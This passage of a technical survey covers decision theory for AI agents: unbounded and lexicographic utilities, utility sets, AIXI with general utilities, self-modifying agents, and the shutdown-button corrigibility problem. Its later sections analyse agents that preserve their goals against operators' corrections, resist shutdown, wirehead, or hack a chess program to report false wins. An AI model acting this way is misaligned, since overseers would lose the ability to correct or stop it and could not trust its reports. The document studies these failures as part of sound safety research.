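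Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a similar contradiction without assuming a utility function, completeness or transitivity. It assumes that there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, that improving every part of an infinite mixture improves the mixture, and that no two lotteries can each be better than the other. Allowing arbitrarily bad outcomes as well adds another problem, because a gamble's expected utility can then depend on how the terms are grouped. Suppose a gamble gives utilities of 1, −2, 4, −8, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …. The terms of the sum are ½, −½, ½, −½, …. Pairing them from the start gives a total of 0, but setting the first aside and pairing the rest gives ½.

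These preferences can also cost Lin money. Suppose she has one ticket, and a stranger offers to swap it for $100 and a ticket for a separate game. She regards the tickets as equally good, so she spends $50 on the trip to meet him. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket has won $16. Her own is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it, as she would have done whatever his ticket had won. She ends up with the ticket she started with and $50 less, although she followed her preferences at every step.

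### What a bound costs

If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, so do all expected utilities, and no gamble can be better than all of its possible outcomes. But a bound limits the risks an agent will take. Suppose an agent assigns utility n ÷ (n + 100) to a life of n years. A hundred years has utility ½, and no finite lifespan reaches 1. The agent therefore prefers a guaranteed hundred years to an even chance of a trillion years or immediate death.

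The agent also cares less and less about the distant future. After the first million years, another thousand years add only about a ten-millionth to its utility, so the agent would give them up for a chocolate bar today that adds a millionth. The philosopher Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, finds it hard to believe that rationality requires such a trade at any date. His argument assumes that the chocolate adds the same amount of utility however long and happy the rest of the agent's life will be.

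Another of their examples avoids that assumption. Methuselah prefers any nonzero chance of extra years to a certain dollar, provided the number of years is large enough. No bounded real-valued function can represent this preference if the dollar has any value to him, because under such a function a small enough chance of even the best possible future is worth less than the dollar. Aumann argued for bounded utility. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes his argument, if utility is unbounded, there is some prize for which even a tiny chance of winning, with death otherwise, is better than a long and happy life. Russell and Isaacs think Methuselah's preferences seem fine and the case for Countable Independence is strong. They say they don't know which to give up.

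An agent might keep unbounded utilities by restricting the lotteries it considers. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that there is no paradox if extremely good and bad outcomes are sufficiently improbable. Every finite mixture of allowed lotteries can still be allowed, which is all that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) also objects to requiring bounded utility functions, on the grounds that an unbounded function can still assign only finite usefulness to bounded quantities.

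The restriction is hard to combine with beliefs like AIXI's, which weight each program by its length. Adding a few characters to a program can raise the prize it describes from N to 10ᴺ but reduces the program's weight only by a fixed factor. Products of weight and utility can therefore grow without limit. *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* discusses de Blanc's theorem that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded, and disputes how widely the theorem applies.

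Savage's postulates, which imply that utility is bounded, might also be at fault. *Utility need not be bounded* argues that they mishandle infinite games and proposes modified postulates. Every model of Savage's postulates satisfies the modified ones, but some models of the modified postulates have unbounded utility.

### Ranked values

An agent may regard one outcome as infinitely better than another. The simplest way to represent this is to add ∞ and −∞ to the real numbers, but *Surreal Decisions* (2021) gives gambles that this codomain fails to distinguish. Pairs of numbers distinguish gambles better, with (1, 0) for an infinitely good outcome, (−1, 0) for an infinitely bad one and (0, x) for an ordinary outcome of value x. The agent averages each component separately, compares the first components, and uses the second only to break ties.

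| Gamble | Value with ∞ and −∞ | Value as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of ∞ or 0 | ∞ | (0.5, 0) |
| Even chance of ∞ or 10,000 | ∞ | (0.5, 5,000) |
| Even chance of ∞ or −10,000 | ∞ | (0.5, −5,000) |
| 90% chance of ∞, 10% chance of −∞ | Undefined | (0.8, 0) |
| 10% chance of ∞, 90% chance of −∞ | Undefined | (−0.8, 0) |

This is a lexicographic order. Russell and Isaacs illustrate it with Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. The park is better than home, and for her the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. If a lottery gives her the aquarium with probability q and the park with probability p, its value is the pair (q, p), and

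(q, p) ≺ (q′, p′) if q < q′, or if q = q′ and p < p′.

If Maggie could choose only between outcomes that were certain, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 would represent her ranking. But no real-valued function represents her ranking of lotteries. As with the lexicographic ranking of policies, each value of q below 1 would have to be matched with a different fraction, and there are more such values than fractions.

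An agent may prefer the aquarium to the park and the park to home, but also prefer any chance of the aquarium, however small, with home otherwise, to the park for certain. No mixture of the aquarium and home is then exactly as good as the park, so her preferences violate continuity, though they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

The second component can easily become irrelevant. Maggie would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium. An agent that estimates probabilities to many decimal places will rarely find two options exactly tied on the first component, so it will rarely consult the second.

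Longer sequences can represent more than two levels of importance. Russell and Isaacs report a theorem for complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with finitely or countably many possible outcomes. Such preferences satisfy Countable Independence if and only if lexicographically ordered sequences of numbers between −1 and 1 represent them. The sequences may be infinitely long, so an agent may value today's happiness infinitely more than tomorrow's, tomorrow's infinitely more than the next day's, and so on forever. But the sequences always have a first component, so there can't be an endless series of outcomes that are each infinitely better than the last, as there would be if the agent valued each day's happiness infinitely more than the previous day's.

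*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out, in response to Aumann's argument, that infinite utilities don't have to be unbounded. A long and happy life could have infinite utility and also be the best possible outcome, in which case the agent would not risk it for any prize.

### Sets of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a set 𝒰 of utility functions instead of one. For any lotteries L and M,

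L is at least as good as M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in 𝒰.

If some of the functions favour L and others favour M, the agent has no preference between them and isn't indifferent either.

A charity might have no exchange rate between teaching people to read and helping them live to sixty. Its set of utility functions would contain two functions, one for each column of the table, both measured in thousands of people.

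| Programme | Learn to read | Live to sixty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| A with extra lessons | 11 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 3 |
| Even chance of A or B | 7 | 3.5 |

The charity prefers A with extra lessons to A, but it can't compare either of them with B. If it were indifferent between A and B, the extra lessons would make A better than B. It can't compare C with A or B, but it prefers the coin toss between A and B to C. So if the charity could fund only A, B or C for certain, C would be acceptable in the sense that neither alternative is better. Yet no weighting of the two columns makes C the best choice. With positive weights, the coin toss always scores higher than C, so at least one of A and B does too.

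Aumann (1962) dropped completeness and looked for a single function that agrees with every preference the agent does have. The sum of the two columns is such a function for the charity. It gives 12 to A and 9 to B, so anyone who knew only the sum would wrongly conclude that the charity prefers A. Keeping the two columns as separate functions in a set preserves the lack of a ranking between A and B. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that, for any compact set of outcomes, such as a finite set or all sums of money from $0 to $100, a transitive but possibly incomplete preference relation can be represented by a set of continuous utility functions if and only if it satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity.

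The set of functions isn't unique. The charity could add the sum of its two functions to the set without changing its preferences, because a programme that scores at least as high as another on both functions also has at least as high a sum. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of bounded continuous functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set by adding functions together, multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding constants, and taking limits. With one function, this reduces to the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit.

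Continuity is still necessary. McCarthy and colleagues' version requires that if every mixture with some chance of the aquarium, and home otherwise, is better than the park, then home is at least as good as the park. Maggie's preferences violate this condition, so no set of real-valued expected utility functions represents them. This condition and independence are together enough for such a set to exist when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, as it does with finitely many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues prove that for every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both conditions but have no such set. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) shows that some stronger continuity conditions allow every function in the set to be bounded.

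Maggie's and the charity's values are both pairs of real numbers. If the charity compared its pairs lexicographically, with reading first, it would prefer A to B and have complete preferences. The signature u: O → ℝ² therefore doesn't determine an agent's preferences without a rule for comparing the pairs. An agent with incomplete preferences also needs a rule for choosing between options it can't compare. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) mentions one such rule, staying with the status quo.

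### The never-pressed button

A bounded, real-valued utility function can still be impossible for a program to evaluate. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski describes an agent that can press a button on any day. A world has utility 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. Each world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day.

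Suppose a program could calculate this utility to within 1. Given the string of all zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 after reading some finite number of digits, say the first 500. Given a string whose first 1 is in place 501, it would read the same 500 zeros and print the same number, but the correct answer is 10. The argument works for any number of digits, so no such program exists.

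The function fails because it isn't continuous. A function on infinite trajectories is continuous if, for any trajectory and any margin of error, a long enough beginning of the trajectory determines the utility to within that margin. (This condition is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom.) Here, after any finite number of days without a press, the utility could still be either 10 or −10.

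Discounting would make the function continuous. If a press on day t were worth 20 · 0.99ᵗ − 10, a program could stop reading once the first term was small enough. But a press on day 1,000 would then be worth about −9.999, almost the same as no press. Someone who only wants the agent to press the button eventually would not value a late press so little.

Demski argues that an agent can have the original preference without evaluating whole worlds, because it needs only the probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose the agent assigns probability ½ to never pressing the button and 1/2^(t+1) to pressing it on day t. After n days without a press, the probability of an eventual press is 1 ÷ (2ⁿ + 1). The agent's expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses the button at once.

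Kosoy replies that the calculation is easy only because the beliefs are simple. In her example, someone presses the button on day n if a randomly chosen computer program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate the program for any given number of days. But the probability that someone ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. She also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable case first. Demski also finds such functions strange if utility is a function on worlds, but natural if we start from an agent's expectations about events.

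Demski's example shows that a computable agent can sometimes act on an uncomputable utility function, and Kosoy's shows that whether it can depends on its beliefs. Even with manageable beliefs, the original preference never gives the agent a reason to press the button today rather than tomorrow, so an agent that is always certain it will press the button later can put it off forever.

### AIXI with other utility functions

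Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function of the type

u: H\* ∪ H^∞ → ℝ⁺.

Here H is the set of possible steps, each consisting of an action and the percept that follows. H\* is the set of finite histories, H^∞ the set of infinite ones, and ℝ⁺ the set of non-negative real numbers.

Finite histories enter the domain because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. As a result, the agent's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. For example, it might assign ¼ to 0 and ¼ to 1, leaving ½ unassigned. One interpretation is that the missing ½ is the probability that the interaction ends there, perhaps because the agent dies, so the agent needs a utility for the history up to that point. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as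 ignorance about what comes next.

Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the supremum. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so infinitely many of these policies choose the same first action. Infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to each possible first percept, and so on. These shared choices define a new policy. For any number of steps, infinitely many policies in the sequence agree with it for that long. If u is continuous, the new policy's value therefore equals the supremum.

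Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a discontinuous utility function with no optimal policy. An agent gets a reward only the first time it takes action 1, and if it does so at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, without discounting. Waiting until step 10 earns 0.9 and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step. As t grows, the policy "wait until step t" agrees with "wait forever" for more steps and its reward approaches 1, but waiting forever earns 0. Demski's function is also discontinuous, but it has an optimal policy, which is to press the button today. Continuity is therefore sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary.

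With finitely many actions and percepts, continuity also implies that utility is bounded. Utility in the St Petersburg game is unbounded and so not continuous. Histories that begin with many tails can end in prizes of any size, so no beginning of the all-tails history determines its utility to within a fixed margin. Because a continuous u is bounded, adding a constant can make all its values non-negative without changing the agent's preferences under the death interpretation.

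### Death or ignorance

The treatment of missing probability can reverse an agent's choice. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a ½ chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count for 1/2ᵗ. A cautious policy that always takes action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. A risky policy always takes action 2. If stopping means death, the agent keeps only the rewards it has already received, and the risky policy is worth

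2 · (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

When stopping represents ignorance about what comes next, Wyeth and Hutter use a Choquet integral, a way of averaging with non-additive probabilities. In this environment, it assigns each history that stops the utility of its worst infinite continuation. Every reward is 1 or 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step.

| Steps completed by the risky policy | Probability | Utility if the agent dies | Utility of the worst continuation |
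|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| t | 1/2^(t+1) | 2 − 2/2ᵗ | 2 − 1/2ᵗ |
| Expected value | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The last figure is the sum, over all t from 0, of (2 − 1/2ᵗ)/2^(t+1), which equals 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. The cautious policy has no missing probability, so it is still worth 1. The agent therefore chooses the cautious policy if missing probability is interpreted as death, and the risky policy if it is interpreted as ignorance. The Choquet integral is pessimistic, but it is calculated as if the interaction continues, and here the worst continuation is better than death.

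The reversal depends on which rewards count as possible. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the risky policy's Choquet value would fall to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two methods agree whenever rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0.

Under the death interpretation, the zero point of the rewards also matters. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, the cautious policy earns 0 and the risky policy earns 1/3, so the agent prefers the risky one. Subtracting a constant from u would still leave the agent's preferences unchanged, but subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the utility of long histories more than that of short ones. If all rewards are negative, death ends the losses, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents.

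### What can be computed from below

Wyeth and Hutter's computability result concerns lower semicomputable quantities. A program can produce estimates of such a quantity that never fall and that converge to the true value, though it may never be able to compute how close they are. Chaitin's constant is an example, because a program can estimate it by running more and more other programs and adding the probability of each one that halts. AIXI's initial beliefs are also lower semicomputable.

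If u is a continuous, lower semicomputable function on infinite histories and the environment model is lower semicomputable, then the highest Choquet value that any policy can achieve is also lower semicomputable. Under the same assumptions, the Choquet value of a particular policy is lower semicomputable if the probabilities that the policy and environment jointly produce are lower semicomputable.

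When the value takes the form of a Choquet integral, each finite history has exactly the utility of its worst continuation. Further computation may then reveal that a history continues where it had seemed to stop, but this can only raise the estimated value or leave it unchanged. This guarantee can fail if the agent can give finite histories other utilities. For example, with negative rewards and the death interpretation, a history that stops early avoids later losses, so discovering that it continues lowers the estimate, which had been too high.

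Lower semicomputability doesn't give the agent a practical way to find its best policy. Wyeth and Hutter note that their theorem doesn't directly improve known methods for approximating AIXI, because those methods need only a weaker property. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute it.

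## Agents that can change their own utility function

Most of the models described so far give an agent one fixed utility function. A robot that can edit its own software might replace its function partway through a run. It then has a sequence of functions, u₁, u₂, u₃, …, where uₜ is the one it holds at step t. Each can have an ordinary type such as H → [0, 1], but the types don't specify which one the agent should use to evaluate the future. That choice largely determines whether the agent will want to change its function.

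### Actions with two parts

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, make the choice of utility function part of the action. Let A be the set of world actions (the things the agent can do to its environment), E the set of percepts, and 𝒰 a set of utility functions. At each step the agent chooses a pair

(aₜ, uₜ₊₁) from A × 𝒰.

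The environment responds to aₜ, and uₜ₊₁ is the function the agent will hold at the next step. To stay as it is, the agent chooses uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. Every function in 𝒰 has the type

u: (A × E)\* → [0, 1],

where (A × E)\* is the set of finite sequences of world actions and percepts. The agent gets one such value at every step, with later values discounted by a factor γ.

This domain omits the agent's choices of utility function. Two histories that differ only in which utility functions the agent held are the same input, so every function in 𝒰 assigns them the same utility. Everitt and colleagues call this property modification-independence. They also assume that the agent's beliefs have this property, so the agent never expects a percept to depend on how it has modified itself.

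They also describe a model in which the agent chooses its next policy. The agent has to choose from a list of names for policies, such as computer programs, because it can't choose from all policies. A policy is a function from histories to actions, and the histories record earlier choices of policy. If every policy were available, there would be more of these functions than there are policies, which is a contradiction, so some policies have no name.

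If a policy ignores past modifications, a construction like Shah's for the twitching robot gives a utility function that makes it optimal. So, at least for such policies, changing the utility function can produce any behaviour that changing the policy can.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in these models. A learning algorithm may keep revising which action it takes in each state, but it still follows one fixed rule that maps histories to actions. Rewriting the agent's source code does count, and so does physical damage, such as when a Mars rover hits a rock and damages its computer.

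### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. At step t, each agent maximizes the expected value of the sum in its row of the table, where hₖ is the record of world actions and percepts up to step k.

| Agent | Sum | Policy it expects to choose later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ · uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² · uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … | Its current policy |
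| Ignorant | uₜ(hₜ) + γ · uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² · uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … | Its current policy |
| Realistic | uₜ(hₜ) + γ · uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² · uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … | Whichever policy it will have by then |

The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The other two agents evaluate all future steps with their current utility function, and differ only in what they expect themselves to do.

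Suppose the paperclip robot's utility is the number of clips it makes, and it can make five. Someone offers it a new utility function that always returns 100. Dividing these utilities by 100 would put them in the range from 0 to 1. With the new function, the robot would have no reason to make clips, so assume it would make none.

| Robot | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice | Clips made |
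|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 5 | Accept | 0 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either | 0 or 5 |
| Realistic | 0 | 5 | Refuse | 5 |

The ignorant robot expects to make five clips even if it accepts, because it doesn't realize the new function will change its behaviour. The realistic robot's expectation of 0 clips depends on the assumption that the changed robot would stop working, but the new function gives the changed robot no reason to stop either. If the changed robot would keep making clips with probability p, accepting is worth 5p, so the realistic robot still refuses unless p is 1.

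Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. The theorem for the hedonistic agent uses a function u′ that always returns 1, the highest possible utility. A policy that installs u′ at every step gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can get more, so installing u′ is optimal after any history, even if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its behaviour. It is less clear what the agent does afterwards. It might not care whether anyone shuts it down, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, which could make it hard to stop.

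The theorem about the ignorant agent shows that, if the available policies ignore past modifications, the agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they self-modify after some history. An ignorant agent can therefore maximize its value function and still destroy its own computer.

For the realistic agent, the theorem assumes that the initial policy is optimal by u₁. Every policy the agent later adopts then chooses actions as good by u₁ as those the initial policy would have chosen. At each step of the proof, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally by u₁ after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so adopting this successor has a lower expected u₁ than keeping the initial policy, and an agent that acts optimally won't adopt it.

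The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the code run faster. It also allows a successor that would act badly in situations the agent's actions will never lead to. Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, for an agent that modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

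A realistic agent that protects its utility function can still manipulate the function's input, as with a delusion box. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A realistic agent doesn't make this change, because its future self would play worse chess. But it might hack the chess program to report a win after every move, since that changes only the function's input.

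### Why agents might protect their goals

Steve Omohundro argued informally that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to preserve their utility functions. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If someone persuaded the agent to want to burn them, it would then work against its original goal, so it has a reason to resist.

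He sums up the argument as "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". A hedonistic agent could agree, since for that agent "your utility" means whatever function it will hold at the time. The argument works only if the agent judges the future by its present function and predicts how a modification would affect its behaviour, and maximizing expected utility doesn't guarantee either condition.

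Even a realistic agent will risk corrupting its goals if the expected gain is large enough. Suppose an upgrade would let the robot make ten clips instead of five, but has a 40% chance of corrupting its goal, after which it would make none. The expected output with the upgrade is 0.6 · 10 = 6 clips, which is more than five, so the realistic robot accepts it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent knows how each modification will affect it.

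The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, as measured by its current utility function. But Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that logic limits how well a system can reason about itself. If the agent's method of reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the method becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, while a method that is too weak prevents it from approving obviously good ones.

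Designers might instead try to make an agent averse to modifying itself. Omohundro thinks the agent would treat this aversion as an obstacle and work around it, perhaps by building another agent to run the modified code. Everitt and colleagues think a realistic agent needs no penalty for self-modification, and note that it would be hard to write a penalty that still allowed useful changes.

Goal preservation can also prevent changes that the designers want. Many learning agents explore by occasionally trying actions that look inferior. This lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It may also resist operators who want to correct a mistaken u₁.

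Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents that learn what people want. Suppose customers are about to vote on whether the robot should make clips or staples, and each result is equally likely. The robot can make five of either. In one design, it starts with a function that counts clips, and its software replaces this with a function that counts staples if staples win. A realistic robot disables the replacement because it expects 5 clips if it does and ½ · 5 = 2.5 clips if it doesn't.

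In another design, the robot keeps a single function on histories, which counts whichever item won the vote. Following the vote is now worth 5, while making clips regardless is worth 2.5. Both designs make the same products if nobody interferes, but the second puts the customers' answer into the function's input, so the robot never has to change its function. (It might still have a reason to influence the vote, if one item were easier to make.)

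### When a change of function affects the outcome

Omohundro lists three exceptions to his argument, all of which arise because a physical system has to store its utility function somewhere. The most direct exception is a utility function that refers to the stored function. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of steps during which its stored function is the one that always returns 0. With ten steps left, keeping its present function yields a utility of 0, while switching immediately yields about 10. A realistic agent switches, and this is a success by the standard of its original function.

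In the other two cases, the agent can care only about the usual things, and changing its utility function has side effects. Storing a large utility function may take a lot of resources, so an agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. It might also start to value revenge and let others see this, to deter them from harming it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea of such deterrents.

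Self-modification can deter others only if they can tell how the agent has changed. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies environments that can read the agent's code but not alter it. Suppose a customer can inspect the paperclip robot's code and offers to put fifty clips in its tray if it replaces its planner with a program that does nothing. A realistic robot accepts, because its original utility function ranks fifty clips above five. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which assumes that percepts don't depend on self-modifications.

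According to Ring and Orseau, the earlier paper led them to a concept of mortality: an agent that can rewrite itself may lose the ability to maximize its utility function. In the model with the delusion box, which they developed next, the environment can also write the agent's code. After each action it returns an observation and a program c, which is the agent's code for the next step. The agent's value for action a after history h is

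v(h, a) = the sum, over all observations and programs c, of their probability · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))],

where h′ is the history after the action and w is a weight for that step. The term c(h′) is the action that the new program would choose. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, this one judges the future by its present function and expects its new code to act.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent has a utility of 1 while its code matches the original and 0 otherwise, so its utility function depends explicitly on the agent's code. The agent protects this code even when doing so prevents it from learning. For example, once it assigns a high enough probability to an action making the environment delete its code for one step, it never tries that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

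### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose initial choice may fall short of the best expected value by up to ε. Without the ability to self-modify, an agent that stays within this margin after every history never loses more than ε. With it, the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with going back to the original policy, can be as large as

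the smaller of ε ÷ γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

The second quantity is the most utility any agent can get. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limits are as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, the most the agent could have had |

The growth comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent multiplies losses that start at step 67 by 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.00096. Losing all 10 units from then on therefore reduces total value, discounted to step 1, by less than 0.01, so a successor that fails completely at step 67 is within the margin of error. A stronger discount makes the problem appear sooner. If γ is 0.5, the agent could lose everything by step 9.

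The bound limits only the expected loss, so an agent may also do badly immediately in a rare case. Suppose an alarm has one chance in 1,000 of sounding at the first step, and the agent adopts a successor that gets nothing after an alarm. With γ = 0.9, the loss after an alarm is 9, but the expected loss is only 0.009.

Losses from errors of knowledge don't grow like this. If an agent always chooses the best action according to a utility function that is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. Losses from inaccurate beliefs about the environment or an incorrect discount factor don't increase over time either. The agent has no reason to replace a policy that looks optimal to it with one that looks worse.

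Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and many agents may do much better. They also assume that no one corrects the agent along the way. An agent that cares only about discounted utility has lost at most ε by its own standards. The result is a concern for designers who discount the future only to make planning easier and care as much about step 67 as about step 1.

Parts of an agent other than its utility function can also change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent at time t by its set of hypotheses, its learning algorithm, its rule for accepting edits, its memory, and its reward or utility interface. It warns that if edits can expand the set of hypotheses without limit, the agent may stop generalizing correctly from a finite number of corrections. Keeping the utility function fixed wouldn't prevent this.

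### An agent inside its environment

Everitt and colleagues' model clearly separates actions on the world from changes to the agent. A real robot might overheat its own processor or persuade an engineer to rewrite its software, and it is unclear whether these are actions on the world or self-modifications. Tětek and colleagues note that when the agent is part of its environment, it may be impossible to define self-modification precisely.

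If a world-state includes everything in the robot's memory, it includes the utility function stored there. A utility function defined on complete world-states can therefore depend on which utility function the robot holds. The domain then no longer guarantees modification-independence, so the designers have to choose a function whose value does not depend on the stored one.

AIXI can't represent such changes to itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it treats its policy as outside the environment, where nothing can overwrite it, much as a person playing a video game doesn't expect the game to alter her brain. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can scramble its decisions. Because AIXI plans its future actions instead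 of predicting them, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

One remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call one such agent "joint AIXI". But AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its candidate programs can produce, so none of those programs describes the agent correctly. Programs also gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the actions, which can distort what the agent learns about its environment.

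In the simplest test, each percept just repeats the agent's latest action, which is 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts shrinks to 0. Under AIXI's ordinary beliefs, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number. Rescaling the joint probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments. The proof of failure also relies on the worst possible actions, which joint AIXI may never choose, so it is unknown whether the agent would fail in practice.

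Another approach is to widen the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses are universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the correct probabilities. To meet this condition, the paper uses reflective oracles, which are mathematical devices that let programs answer questions about other programs with access to the same oracle.

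These agents treat their own actions as evidence about others like them. If two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to choose as it does, so each has a reason to cooperate.

A realistic agent needs to forecast what a modified version of itself would do, and self-prediction could provide that forecast. Self-prediction does not settle whether uₜ or uₜ₊₁ should evaluate the forecast. Reflective oracles also assume unlimited computation, so Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how an earlier version of AIXI that uses them would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable.

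An agent that predicts its own actions may not trust itself. In an example from *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, an agent on an island can easily swim to a better one, but it isn't certain that it would swim after jumping in. With illustrative utilities of 5 for staying, 10 for reaching the other island and −100 for drowning, jumping has an expected utility of 10 − 110q, where q is the probability the agent assigns to letting itself sink. If q is above about 4.5%, the agent stays and never discovers that it would have swum. An agent that plans all its future actions, as AIXI does, would jump in and swim, but it couldn't foresee how radiation would affect its decisions. Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would behave almost optimally in a deterministic environment, but has since marked it as broken.

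## The shutdown button and the domain of utility

A realistic agent judges every change to its utility function by its current one, so it may resist an operator who wants to correct that function or switch the agent off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether a utility function could remove this motive to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction without manipulating anyone, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

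They study the problem in miniature, with a button that should make the agent shut down. A utility function U has to meet at least five conditions:

1. U favours shutting down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U favours building other agents only if those agents also obey the button.
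5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes its normal utility function, U_N.

Uncertainty about what people want doesn't meet these conditions by itself. In an example from the paper, an agent has to maximize people's inner satisfaction and doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It has a reason to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### A correction of four clips

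In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, and takes a second action a₂. The observation reveals whether someone has pressed the button. The utility function has the type

U: A₁ × O × A₂ → ℝ,

so its input is the agent's complete history. The programmers have two functions to build it from. U_N is their first attempt to specify what they want and may contain mistakes, while U_S favours shutting down. The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does.

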